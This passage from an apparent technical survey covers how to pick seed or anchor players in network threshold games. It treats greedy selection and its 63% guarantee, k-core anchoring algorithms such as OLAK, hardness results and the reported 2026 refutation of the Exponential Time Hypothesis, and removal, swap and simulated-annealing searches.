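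When players cost different amounts, the natural change is to divide each player's marginal contribution by their cost. *OLAK*, a 2017 paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues on choosing anchors, ranks candidates by the number of followers gained per unit of cost and skips anyone the remaining budget can't cover. This rule can use the budget badly. Suppose the budget is 10, one player costs 1 and adds 2 active players, and another costs 10 and adds 15. The cheaper player has the better ratio (2 against 1.5), so the rule picks that player first, can no longer afford the other, and ends with 2 active players instead of 15. A simple fix is to compare the finished set with the best single player the whole budget could cover, and keep whichever is better.

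### The 63% guarantee

Much of the greedy procedure's popularity comes from a 2003 paper by Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos on choosing the first customers for a product that spreads by word of mouth. They proved that, in their models, a greedily chosen set of customers reaches on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as many people as the best set of the same size.

The proof requires $f$ to be submodular. Zigliotto's *Past-Aware Game-Theoretic Centrality* gives the usual definition, which is that if $S$ is contained in $T$, adding a player $u$ outside $T$ increases $f(S)$ by at least as much as it increases $f(T)$. In addition, $f$ must never decrease as the set grows, and it must be zero for the empty set. The guarantee then follows in a few lines from a 1978 argument by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

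Let $S^*$ be the best set of $b$ players and $S_i$ the greedy set after $i$ choices. Adding all of $S^*$ to $S_i$ would bring the total to at least $f(S^*)$. By submodularity, the members of $S^*$ add no more as a group than the sum of what each would add to $S_i$ alone. There are $b$ of them, so at least one would close $1/b$ of the gap between $f(S_i)$ and $f(S^*)$. The greedy choice adds at least as much as that player, so

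$$f(S^*) - f(S_{i+1}) \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{b}\Big)\big(f(S^*) - f(S_i)\big).$$

After $b$ choices, the gap to the optimal value $f(S^*)$ is at most a fraction $(1-1/b)^b$ of that value. This fraction is always below $1/e$, or about 37%, so the chosen players achieve at least 63% of the optimum. The guarantee is better for small budgets, at 75% with two players and about 67% with five.

When two players are chosen, greedy selection can achieve as little as 75% of the best possible total. For example, twelve people stand in two rows of six. Player A would bring in the whole front row, player B the whole back row, and player C three people from each. Each would add six people, so greedy selection may choose C first. Adding A or B next brings in only three more, for a total of nine, whereas A and B together bring in all twelve.

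The same argument covers players with different costs. When the ratio rule first picks a player the remaining budget can't cover, the set so far plus that player is worth at least 63% of the best affordable set. By submodularity, the player adds no more to the set than they are worth alone. Either the set or the player alone must therefore be worth at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best affordable set, so the repair in the last section's example works in general.

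### What the random thresholds do

The guarantee depends on how the players' thresholds are distributed. In one model by Kempe and his co-authors, each player gives each neighbour a weight, with the weights adding up to at most one, and joins when the total weight of active neighbours reaches the player's threshold. The coordinator doesn't know the thresholds, which are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and aims to maximise the average spread.

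This makes $f$ submodular because the thresholds can be replaced by a random choice of neighbour. At the start, each player picks at most one neighbour, choosing each with probability equal to that neighbour's weight, and then copies that neighbour. The chance of joining is the same as before. For example, if the active neighbours have a total weight of 0.4, a random threshold lies below 0.4 with probability 0.4, and the player has picked one of those neighbours with the same probability.

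Once everyone has picked, a player ends up active exactly when their chain of copying leads back to a seed. Each seed then has a fixed group of players who copy it directly or through others, and the total spread is the number of players in at least one seed's group. A new seed adds only the players whom no earlier seed covers, so it adds no more to a larger set of seeds than to a smaller set contained in it. This holds for every outcome of the lottery, so it also holds on average.

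The proof requires earlier active neighbours to add at least as much to a player's chance of joining as later ones. Suppose a player has two neighbours, each of weight one half. If the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each active neighbour adds 50 percentage points, so the condition holds. It fails if the coordinator knows that the threshold is 1, because the first neighbour then adds nothing and the second adds 100 points. It can also fail when the threshold is random. If the player joins after one neighbour 10% of the time and otherwise waits for both, the first neighbour adds 10 points and the second adds 90.

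Como and colleagues also conclude that adding players greedily is not a workable way to approximate the smallest sufficient set, because the function that Kempe and his co-authors maximise is no longer submodular when thresholds are fixed. Their algorithm instead starts with every player in the set and removes players.

Even where the guarantee holds, applying it takes some work. Požar (2026), in *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization*, studies a related model, the independent cascade, in which each newly active player gets one chance to activate each neighbour, with a known probability of success. In this model, choosing the best seeds, the players to activate first, is NP-hard. Computing the average spread from even one given set of seeds is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Požar proves that this holds even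 if the spread stops after three steps.

Practical methods therefore estimate the spread. A common one picks a random player, draws at random which links would carry influence, and records everybody who could have activated that player. After many draws, multiplying the share of records that contain at least one seed by the number of players gives the estimate. Choosing seeds then means finding the $b$ players who together appear in the most records. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard but has the same 63% guarantee, according to *Opinion Dynamics* (2025). For this problem, *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026) gives a sampled greedy algorithm that reaches at least $1 - 1/e - 2\epsilon$ of the best value with probability at least one third, where a smaller error $\epsilon$ requires more samples. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is about 53% of the best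 value, and the chance that ten independent runs all fall short of it is less than 2%.

Approximate scores can work well even without a guarantee. Požar tried several on 263 combinations of network and budget, with networks of up to 2.39 million players. One of the fast methods had a median shortfall of 0.644% from the best result found by any method. Greedy choice is therefore close to a solved problem when word of mouth spreads with random, independent chances.

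### Known thresholds

In the lit row of ten readers, anchors at readers 1 and 10 keep every lamp on. Greedy selection with a budget of two can do worse. Any single anchor keeps only its own lamp on, because the row still unravels towards it from any unanchored end, so all ten candidates tie at 1. If the tie-break picks reader 5, the best second choice is reader 10, since the two anchors then keep everyone between them lit. Six lamps stay on instead of ten.

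If greedy breaks the first tie at random, it keeps eight lamps on average and finds the best pair only when it starts at an end. The guarantee doesn't apply because a reader's marginal contribution can rise as the set grows, which submodularity rules out. Reader 10 contributes 1 to the empty set, 5 to a set containing only reader 5, and 9 to a set containing only reader 1.

This also rules out a popular way of saving time. When $f$ is submodular, a candidate's contribution in an earlier round is an upper limit on its current one, so the CELF algorithm, which Požar describes, does not recompute contributions for candidates whose old values are already too low. Here a candidate with an old contribution of 1 can have a current one of 9.

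Greedy can do much worse than six out of ten, and no fixed percentage of the best result is guaranteed. Suppose a network consists of a row of 100 readers and a separate ring with two tails of two people each. The readers in the ring keep their lamps on without help. An anchor at the end of a tail saves both people in that tail, whereas a single anchor anywhere in the row saves only itself. With a budget of two, greedy therefore anchors the ends of the two tails and saves four people, while anchoring both ends of the row would save 100. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which greedy never chooses anyone from a chain that makes up half of the network.

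The same problem arises in some cases when the aim is to start activity. In the row of ten inactive readers, greedy finds a smallest sufficient set of six. The first seed is arbitrary, but after that, seeding someone two places away adds more because the reader in between also joins. The problem arises when players need three or more active neighbours, because the first two seeds then cannot bring in anyone else.

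Zigliotto measured this on a network of 1,266 students at the University of California, Irvine, linked by 6,451 message ties in a Facebook community. Each player became active once $K$ neighbours were active and stayed active afterwards, and the budget was $2K$ seeds. The last column of the table is for Zigliotto's own rule, which takes the budget into account.

| Active neighbours needed ($K$) | Seeds | Share active, greedy | Share active, budget-aware rule |
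|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 80.8% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 41.4% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8% | 51.0% |

At $K=4$, only 0.6% of the students were active after greedy seeding. That is eight people, the seeds themselves, so they brought in nobody else. A different set of eight seeds brought in more than half of the students.

The budget-aware rule instead scores each candidate by how much they would add, on average, if the rest of the final set were chosen at random. In the row of ten readers with a budget of two, reader 1 would add an average of 5 to one randomly chosen other reader, and reader 5 would add about 2.8. The rule therefore picks an end first. One place is then left, so the second choice is an ordinary greedy step, which picks the other end.

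Averages like this take a lot of computation for a full cascade. Zigliotto has a fast formula only for the number of players who would join in the first round, and uses the seeds it selects as candidates for the whole cascade. These budget-aware seeds sometimes do worse than greedy. On 100 small networks of 25 players, with $K=3$, they reached 51.3% of the players on average, against 55.8% for greedy and 75.6% for the best possible seeds. With $K=4$, they reached 49.2%, against 39.4% for greedy and 56.6% for the best possible seeds. Looking ahead isn't needed for submodular problems, where Zigliotto proves a guarantee of only about half of the best value and finds little gain over greedy on real networks.

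### Weighing one anchor against a pair

For $k=2$, a heuristic is unnecessary because Bhawalkar and colleagues give an algorithm that always finds the best set of anchors for a network that starts out active. It runs in time proportional to the number of players and links.

The algorithm first finds the 2-core, whose members stay without help, and merges them into a single point, the root. The network then consists of trees, one of which contains the root. An anchor in that tree keeps everyone on the path between itself and the root, because each person on the path has a neighbour on either side who stays. In the other trees, which have no connection to the core, a lone anchor keeps only itself, and keeping a path requires an anchor at each end.

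The algorithm therefore compares two ways of spending two anchors:

1. In the root's tree, find the player furthest from the root. Count the players an anchor there would save. Treat them as part of the root, find the furthest player again, and count how many more a second anchor would save.
2. In the other trees, find the longest path. Count the players that anchors at its two ends would save.
3. If the two single anchors save more in total, place the first of them. Otherwise, place the pair at the ends of the longest path.
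4. Merge everybody saved into the root and repeat.

Suppose the core has tails of four and three players, and a separate row has ten. One anchor at the end of each tail saves $4+3=7$ players, while a pair of anchors in the row saves ten, so the pair comes first. If the row had only six players, the tail of four would come first. The plain greedy method would choose the tails in both cases.

The merging in step 4 also matters because, once a pair of anchors keeps a row of players active, anyone on a side branch of that row has a path to the root, and a single anchor can save that branch. When fewer than five anchors are left to place, the algorithm checks every way of placing them, since choosing a pair at that point may leave an odd anchor with no useful position.

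The proof is an exchange argument. Bhawalkar and colleagues show that they can move the anchors of any best solution to the places the algorithm chose without losing any players. In one lemma, they prove that whenever a separate tree receives at least two anchors, some best arrangement puts two of them at the ends of its longest path. The argument depends on $k$ being 2, because a player who needs two neighbours can stay as a link in a path, and a path has only two ends. A path cannot support a player who needs three, and the coordinator may have to anchor a large group before any anchor has a follower.

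### Three or more neighbours

For $k \geq 3$, Bhawalkar and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to find an anchored core within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the largest possible, for any $\epsilon > 0$. An arbitrary set of anchors is already within a factor of $n$, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better factor unless P = NP. (An algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few researchers believe.)

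The proof builds a network out of the set cover problem, the problem of deciding whether a few sets from a given list contain every element between them. Each set becomes a small tree of players whose root has only $k-1$ neighbours and so leaves unless anchored. Each element becomes a long column of players, and the player at the top stays only if the tree of some set containing that element stays. The columns are linked so that if one empties, the others do too, except for patches around any anchors inside them. A budget of $b$ anchors can then keep almost the whole network if some $b$ sets cover all the elements, and almost none of it otherwise. Lengthening the columns makes this difference as large as one likes.

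The same result holds when the coordinator has a somewhat larger budget. Bhawalkar and colleagues extend the construction to an algorithm that may use several times as many anchors as the solution it is compared with, as long as the multiple grows more slowly than the logarithm of the network's size.

For $k\geq 3$ the anchor problem is W[2]-hard in the budget $b$. This is strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable in $b$, meaning that no algorithm solves it with a running time that may grow very quickly in $b$ but grows only modestly with the network. *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks Gets Harder* shows that even for $k=3$ the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of players to be kept active, which is larger than the budget.

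The same paper proves that the problem remains NP-hard on planar networks, those that can be drawn without crossing links, even when nobody has more than $k+2$ neighbours. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable in the budget on planar networks for $k \geq 7$, but anchors can keep few players active in that case. If $b$ anchors keep $N$ players active, counting themselves, the network among those $N$ players has fewer than $3N$ links, so their neighbour counts within it sum to less than $6N$. Everyone except the anchors must have at least seven neighbours in this network, so $7(N-b) < 6N$, and hence $N < 7b$.

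Networks that resemble trees are a more useful exception. Bhawalkar and colleagues solve the problem exactly, for any $k$, on networks with small treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Their method also allows thresholds and anchoring costs to differ between players. The running time contains the factor $(3(k+1)^2)^w$, where $w$ is the treewidth plus one. For $k=3$, this factor is 2,304 on a tree and about 12 billion at a treewidth of five. Zhang and colleagues point out that real social networks usually do not have small treewidth.

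Starting activity is no easier. To prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, Como and colleagues translate 3-SAT into a network under the majority rule. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. In the network:

- Each variable becomes a linked pair of players, one standing for "true" and one for "false". Extra neighbours with no other links ensure that the coordinator must seed somebody in or beside each pair.
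- Each clause becomes a player with four neighbours: the players for its three alternatives, and a hub that the coordinator also has to seed.
- A clause player needs two active neighbours out of four. The hub is one, so at least one of the three alternatives must be active too.

With one seed per variable and one for the hub, the cascade reaches everybody exactly when the seeds represent an assignment that satisfies every clause. A quick method for finding the smallest sufficient set would therefore solve 3-SAT.

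Computer scientists usually call this problem target set selection, and even an approximate solution is hard to guarantee. This is easiest to show when some players watch others who don't watch them back. The set cover problem again provides an example, with a player for each set, a player for each element and a crowd of players that outnumbers the sets. An element joins when any set containing it is active, each crowd member joins when all the elements are active, and the sets join when the whole crowd is active. Seeding the sets of a cover therefore activates everyone. Conversely, if there are fewer seeds than crowd members, some crowd member is unseeded, so all the elements must be active before any unseeded set can join. Replacing each seeded element with a set that contains it then gives a cover no larger than the group of seeds. The smallest sufficient group of seeds is thus exactly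 as large as the smallest cover. Bhawalkar and colleagues cite the result that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can approximate set cover to within a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the problem's size, so the same limit applies here.

### Bounds that fell in October 2026

NP-hardness implies only that a fast algorithm is unlikely. To bound how slow the best algorithm must be, theorists often use a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables, for some fixed $c>0$.

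Combined with the reductions just described, the hypothesis gives sharp bounds. Como and colleagues turn a formula with $s-1$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network of $2s+5m$ players. Since the hypothesis also covers formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable, it implies that finding the smallest sufficient set takes time exponential in the number of players. The proof of W[2]-hardness for anchors starts from the dominating set problem, which asks for $b$ players who together are linked to everyone else. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm for either problem can do much better than trying every group of $b$ players, which takes roughly $n^b$ steps.

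The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI gave an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a factor polynomial in the formula's size (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation. Both bounds in the previous paragraph are therefore no longer supported, and whether these problems have faster exact algorithms is an open question again.

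The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold. A polynomial-time algorithm for the smallest sufficient set, or for the best anchors with $k\geq3$, would still imply P = NP. The W[2]-hardness results also hold, although the hypothesis was one of the reasons for believing that W[2]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. The new algorithm makes no difference in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

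### Anchors in real networks

The hardness proofs concern worst-case networks. Zhang and colleagues tested greedy choice on ten real networks, from a Facebook sample of 4,039 users to Orkut, a social network with about 3 million users and 117 million links. They estimate that, with direct computation, finding the best single anchor among the 552,339 users of the review site Yelp would take more than a month.

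Their algorithm, OLAK, makes the same choices at least a thousand times faster by ignoring players who can't affect the result. Suppose the coordinator anchors one player and the $k$-core grows. If the anchor is then removed from the larger core, each remaining player loses at most one neighbour and so still has at least $k-1$. All the new followers must therefore already belong to the $(k-1)$-core. OLAK searches only the players in the $(k-1)$-core but not in the $k$-core, together with their neighbours, and works through them in layers according to the order in which they would leave.

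The gains were sometimes large. In Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, a single anchor kept 630 others active. With $k=20$ and 20 anchors, OLAK kept more than 1,000 others active in each of Pokec and the blogging network LiveJournal. On Yelp with $k=30$, anchoring one user kept 31 others active. Only ten of them were direct neighbours of that user, so most of the effect was indirect.

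Picking the best-connected players was much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that chooses the players with the most links from among likely candidates, and it produced no followers on the photo site Flickr. Twenty anchors chosen at random often had none either, since most players in all ten networks have no followers when anchored alone. An anchor gains followers when its neighbours are one supporter short of staying, and a player's number of links is a poor guide to that.

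Zhang and colleagues could compare greedy with the best possible set only in small cases, with one to four anchors on the Facebook network and two anchors on the location-sharing network Brightkite for six values of $k$. Greedy found the best set in nine of these ten cases. For four anchors on Facebook, the exhaustive search took about 63 days and greedy took 0.03 seconds. These results are encouraging, but four anchors leave little room for the joint effects that make greedy fail, so a coordinator with a budget of hundreds of anchors can't conclude much from them.

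There is some evidence that greedy does fall behind at larger budgets. An algorithm called Residual Core Maximization deals with groups directly instead of scoring one anchor at a time. It first splits the players who might become followers into connected groups, and works out how many more active neighbours each player needs. If the budget can convert a whole group, the algorithm repeatedly anchors the player with the most neighbours who still lack support. If it can't, it scores each player by

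$$\alpha(v) = 1 + \sum_{u} \frac{\alpha(u)}{\delta(u)},$$

where the sum runs over $v$'s neighbours among the possible followers and $\delta(u)$ is the number of supporters that $u$ still lacks. A player scores highly if their neighbours are nearly satisfied and themselves well placed to help others. The algorithm then picks the groups that yield the most followers per anchor.

On real social, web and collaboration networks, with budgets of 50 to 250 anchors, it found on average 1.65 times as many followers as earlier algorithms and ran about 500 times faster. Its lead over OLAK was small at the lower budgets and grew with the number of anchors, as one would expect if the followers OLAK missed were people no single anchor could bring in.

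*Enhance Stability of Network by Edge Anchor* (2025) anchors links instead of players, as a firm might by paying for two teams to keep meeting. A link survives if it belongs to enough triangles of mutual contacts, and an anchored link survives regardless. The paper's algorithm, GAS, is still greedy. In each round it anchors the link that saves the most others, and to save time it reuses results for parts of the network that the last anchor did not affect.

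These figures come from computing the $k$-core of a recorded network. Nobody paid the Yelp user or observed whether the 31 followers would otherwise have left, and the researchers chose a single threshold for every user in a network. The comparisons between algorithms are informative because all of them were run on the same networks with the same thresholds. The absolute numbers depend on $k$. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same budget gained relatively few followers when $k$ was small or large.

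## Improving a chosen set by removal and exchange

Greedy selection never removes a player it has chosen, so a poor early pick stays in the set. The alternative is to start with a complete set and revise it. If the coordinator needs everyone active, they can start by subsidising everyone and then look for players to drop. If the number of subsidised places is fixed, they can fill them all and then swap players in and out.

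### Starting with everyone and removing players

Como and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient set by working backwards from the largest one. Their method, the Distributed Optimal Targeting algorithm, runs as follows:

1. Put every player in the set.
2. Pick a player at random. Work out whether that player would be willing to be active if the other members of the set were active and nobody else was.
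3. If the player would be unwilling, change nothing.
4. If the player would be willing and is in the set, remove them.
5. If the player would be willing and is outside the set, put them back with a small probability $\varepsilon$.
6. Return to step 2, keeping a record of the smallest set so far.

The algorithm simulates removals and exchanges on a computer before the coordinator pays anybody. It counts a removed player as inactive from then on, although in the real network that player would join once the others had. If removed players still counted as active, the algorithm could remove everybody from any network where full activity is an equilibrium, and the coordinator would learn nothing about how to start activity.

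In the row of ten readers, for example, the algorithm can remove reader 3 while readers 2 and 4 are in the set. Readers 2 and 4 then have to stay, because each has lost one of the two lit neighbours they need.

Every set the algorithm reaches is sufficient. When the algorithm removes player $i$ from a sufficient set, $i$ is still willing to join if the coordinator holds the remaining members active. Once $i$ joins, the previous set is active again and leads everyone else to join. A sufficient set also stays sufficient when a player is added back. The coordinator can therefore stop the search at any time and have a sufficient set.

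The algorithm can also reach every sufficient set, including the smallest. If a set is sufficient, the players outside it can join in some order until everyone is active. The algorithm can remove them from the full set in the reverse order, because each removal leaves exactly the players whose activity made the removed player willing to join. But it picks players at random, so it may remove them in a different order, and then removal alone can get stuck before reaching the smallest set.

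### The four-player ring

Como and colleagues show this with four players in a ring under the majority rule. Each player needs one active neighbour, so one paid player is enough.

Suppose the algorithm removes player 2 first. Players 1, 3 and 4 are all still removable, because 1 and 3 are both neighbours of 4. If the algorithm removes player 1 or 3 next, two adjacent players remain, so it can remove one of them and ends with a single player. If it removes player 4 next, players 1 and 3 remain, and neither can be removed because neither has a neighbour in the set. The three choices are equally likely, so removal alone stops at two players one time in three.

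The put-back step lets the algorithm escape this trap. With players 1 and 3 in the set, players 2 and 4 would both be willing. If the algorithm puts player 2 back, it can then remove any of the three members. Removing player 1 or 3 leaves an adjacent pair, which can then be reduced to one player. Removing player 2 leads back to the trap, and the algorithm has to try again.

A more thorough test for removal would also solve this ring. *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (2025) extends the method to people whose actions and opinions change together, and its algorithm removes a player whenever the remaining set passes a full check. On the ring, that test would allow removing player 3, since player 1 alone brings in the rest.

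The search still needs the put-back step. In the dark row of ten readers, the seven seeds 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 light every lamp, and dropping any one of them leaves at least one lamp dark. But six seeds are enough. The coordinator can put reader 6 back and then drop both 5 and 7, which leaves 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

### Why the search favours small sets

Take two sufficient sets that differ by one removable player. In a network of $n$ players, the algorithm moves from the larger to the smaller with probability $1/n$ per step, and from the smaller to the larger with probability $\varepsilon/n$. In the long run the moves in the two directions have to balance, so the algorithm spends only $\varepsilon$ times as long at the larger set. Each extra player multiplies the time by $\varepsilon$ again, so the share of time spent at a sufficient set $S$ is

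$$\mu(S) = \frac{\varepsilon^{|S|}}{\sum_{T} \varepsilon^{|T|}},$$

where the sum runs over all sufficient sets $T$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the smallest sets take up all the time, in equal shares. This balance is also why the algorithm puts back only willing players. Adding an unwilling player would keep the set sufficient, but no removal could reverse the step.

On the four-player ring, all 15 non-empty sets are sufficient, and four of them have one member. The algorithm spends 86% of its time at those four when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 99% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

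The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters more on larger networks because larger sets far outnumber smaller ones, even though the search visits each larger set less often. One player is also enough on a ring of 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, which Como and colleagues use in their simulations, the search on that ring would mostly visit sets of around 23 players and would be at a single player about one step in eight billion. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it would spend 59% of its time at a single player. However, a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the search slower. On the four-player ring, the average wait to leave the trap is $2/\varepsilon$ steps, or 20 steps at 0.1 and 200 at 0.01.

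Como and colleagues reduce the waiting by skipping the steps in which the set doesn't change. Their program picks only among the possible moves and gives each return of a player $\varepsilon$ times the weight of a removal. At a smallest set no removal is possible, so the program returns a player at once. For very small $\varepsilon$ it ends up alternating between smallest sets and sets one player larger. This does no harm, because the program keeps the smallest set it has found.

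The proof shows that the search eventually finds the smallest sufficient set, but it does not bound how long this takes. Because finding that set is NP-complete, a modest bound that holds for every network is unlikely.

### What the simulations found

Como and colleagues tested the algorithm under the majority rule on random graphs. On networks small enough to search exhaustively, it found sets as small as the exhaustive search did, using $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $100n^2$ steps. They also ran it 100 times on a single 100-player graph, for up to 100,000 steps, to see how much the results varied between runs. The average size of the smallest set found so far stayed close to the lower end of the sizes the runs were visiting, so one run would have done nearly as well as another.

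They then compared the algorithm with three simpler rules, on dense graphs of up to about 120 players and sparser ones of up to about 50. One rule adds players at random until the set is sufficient, and another adds them in order of number of links. The third, which they call greedy, picks the best-connected inactive player, lets the cascade run, and picks again. It never computes marginal contributions, so the comparison does not show how the algorithm compares with the greedy procedure that Kempe and his co-authors made popular.

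| Method | Computing grows with | Size of the sets found |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | $n^3$ | Larger than in even the short search |
| Most links first | $n^3$ | Similar to greedy |
| Greedy by links, with cascades | $n^2$ | Similar to the short search |
| Short search, $100n$ steps | $n^2$ | Similar to greedy |
| Long search, $1{,}000n^3$ steps | $n^4$ | Smallest |

(The growth rates for the two searches assume that each step checks up to $n-1$ neighbours.)

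For 100 players, the short search takes 10,000 steps and the long one a billion. The comparison includes no lengths in between, so it is unclear how soon the search overtakes greedy. If it needs $1{,}000n^3$ steps, a computer doing ten million steps a second would take 28 hours for 1,000 players and more than three years for 10,000. Zhang and colleagues placed anchors in online networks with up to three million players.

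Como and colleagues tried subsidising the players with the most links, choosing as many as their algorithm had needed to convert everybody. In all but the smaller networks, only about 30% of the players ended up active.

That number overstates the weakness of choosing by links, because a set that is only a few players too small can leave most of the network inactive. When the rule could keep adding players until everyone was active, its sets were about as large as those from the short search. A coordinator could therefore start with the best-connected players and expect to reach everyone, but only with a budget for more players than the smallest sufficient set.

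### Swapping anchors within a fixed budget

When the budget is too small to bring in everyone, the coordinator can exchange one chosen player for another. In models where influence spreads at random, this is a finishing step that takes little computation. Code in *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) goes through the chosen seeds, starting with those whose removal would reduce the spread least. It replaces each in turn with the best alternative, if that alternative beats the old seed by more than a small margin.

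A search that accepts only improving swaps can fail in a threshold game. In the earlier network with a row of 100 readers and a ring with two tails of two people each, greedy saves four people by anchoring the ends of the tails. Everyone in the ring and tails is then active, so a swap can only bring in a reader from the row. That reader saves nobody else, while the abandoned tail loses both its people, so every swap lowers the total from four to three. But after one such loss, swapping the other tail anchor for a second reader in the row nearly always raises the total, and further swaps lead to anchoring both ends of the row, which saves all 100 readers.

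Simulated annealing sometimes accepts changes that worsen the solution, mostly early in the search. Abbas, Laszka and colleagues use it in *Graph-Theoretic Approach for Increasing Participation in Networks With Assorted Resources* to choose anchors in a game where players need a variety of resources rather than a number of active neighbours. Each player holds $s$ of $r$ resources and shares them with neighbours. A player stays as long as they and their active neighbours together hold all $r$. As in the $k$-core, one departure can set off others. The paper's example is an app whose users pool measurements of traffic, parking or the weather.

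Their procedure for a budget of $b$ anchors is:

1. Find who stays without any anchors, and choose $b$ anchors at random from the rest.
2. Swap one randomly chosen anchor for a randomly chosen inactive player.
3. Count the active players again. If there are more than before, keep the swap.
4. If there are $d$ fewer, keep the swap with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ is a number called the temperature. Otherwise undo it.
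5. Lower the temperature and return to step 2.

The temperature starts at 0.5, so at first the search accepts a loss of one player 13.5% of the time and a loss of five about once in 22,000 tries. In the example with the tails, a random start would usually avoid the problem anyway, because both anchors have a 92% chance of beginning in the row.

Abbas and colleagues say that accepting some losses keeps the search from getting stuck. In a run of 10,000 swaps, however, the temperature drops below 0.1 after about 800. From then on the search almost never accepts a loss, so it depends on gains and ties for the rest of the run. The rule always accepts a tie, since $e^0 = 1$, so the anchors can drift between equally good positions until one of them allows a gain.

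Anchors made a large difference in their simulations. The random networks in the table have 3,000 players with about eight links each. The hub networks also have 3,000 players, but newcomers link mostly to players who already have many links.

| Network | Resources needed | Held by each player | Active without anchors | Share anchored | Active with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 2 | 47% | 6% | 80% |
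| Random | 7 | 2 | 0% | 6% | 47% |
| Hubs | 7 | 3 | 48% | 6% | 67% |
| Hubs | 8 | 3 | 14% | 6% | 48% |
| Facebook sample (4,039 users) | 15 | 1 | 18% | 4% | 34% |

In the random network where everybody would otherwise leave, each anchor accounts for about eight active players, including itself. In the Facebook sample, where the anchors come from an exact method, each accounts for about four.

Annealing came close to the exact solution, and greedy did nearly as well. On the Facebook sample, annealing with 20,000 swaps beat greedy. Its clearer advantage is speed, since greedy may need up to 540,000 runs of the game to choose 180 anchors among 3,000 players. Annealing needs one run per swap whatever the budget, and in these networks the gains had levelled off after about 10,000 swaps.

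The effect of anchors depends on how much players need from one another. Abbas and colleagues found that when each player held two resources, the gains were largest if players needed five or six in total, depending on the network. Most players stay without help if they already hold nearly everything they need, and only the anchors stay if players hold very little.

They also prove that when everyone lacks exactly one resource, no anchor has a follower. Two neighbours who lack different resources each supply what the other is missing, so both stay without an anchor, and two who lack the same resource can't help each other. Checking for this case requires no search.

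Annealing requires a full map of the network in advance. Luqman and Jaleel (2024) relax this requirement in *Maximizing User Engagement in Social Networks* by replacing anchors while the game is running.

### More than two effort levels

In many activities, people choose how much effort to give, such as one hour a week or ten. Messina, Como and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Intervention in Non-Binary Super-Modular Games*, let each player choose from a finite list of effort levels. The coordinator sets a minimum level for each player, at a cost that rises with the level, and looks for the cheapest set of minimums from which best responses lead every player to the highest level.

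In their main example, a player's payoff is the linear-quadratic one, restricted to the levels on the list. The coordinator pays player $i$ a bonus for keeping effort at or above the minimum $h_i$. If $a_i$ is the player's standalone return and is below $h_i$, the bonus has to be

$$\lambda_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_i - a_i)^2.$$

This is what the player would lose by choosing $h_i$ instead of $a_i$ when no neighbour makes any effort. Since the bonus grows with the square of the gap between $h_i$ and $a_i$, a small change in effort costs much less to subsidise than a large one.

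Suppose two players can choose effort 0, 1 or 2, and each earns 1.6 times the product of their efforts minus half the square of their own. If neither gets a bonus, both stay at 0. Setting a minimum effort of 2 for player 1 costs 2 and brings player 2 up to 2 as well. A minimum of 1 costs only 0.5 and also leads both players to choose 2. Facing an effort of 1, player 2 earns 1.1 at level 1 and 1.2 at level 2, so chooses 2, and player 1 then prefers 2 as well.

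The search algorithm now moves minimums up and down by one level. It starts with every minimum at the top, then repeatedly picks a player and a direction at random. If the direction is down, it lowers the minimum if the player, with the others at their minimums, would earn at least as much at the current level as at the one below. If the direction is up and the player would earn at least as much one level higher, it raises the minimum with probability $\varepsilon^{d}$, where $d$ is the extra cost. In the long run, the share of time it spends at any set of minimums that works is proportional to $\varepsilon$ to the power of the set's total cost, so when $\varepsilon$ is small it spends most of that time at the cheapest sets.

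The two-player example has the same kind of trap as the ring. If the algorithm first lowers player 2's minimum to 0, it can't then lower player 1's below 2, because player 1 doesn't gain by going from 1 to 2 when player 2 does nothing. To get out, the algorithm has to raise player 2's minimum to 1. It can then lower player 1's to 1 and player 2's back to 0, which cuts the cost from 2 to 0.5.

Looking one level ahead is safe only if each player's payoff has a single peak, meaning that it rises with their own effort up to some level and falls beyond it. Messina and colleagues give a game with levels $-1$, 0 and 1 that violates this condition. A player at 0 whose partner is also at 0 gains 1 by moving up and 3 by moving down. If we checked only upward moves, we would predict that both players climb to 1, but their best responses take both to $-1$. The condition always holds when there are only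 two levels.

They ran the algorithm on random graphs with up to 11 effort levels and on a Facebook network of 334 people with ten levels, where they averaged 1,000 runs. They report the lowest costs found but do not compare them with the true minimum or with a simpler rule's results, so it is unclear how close the search comes to the cheapest plan.

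## Replacing anchors while the game is running

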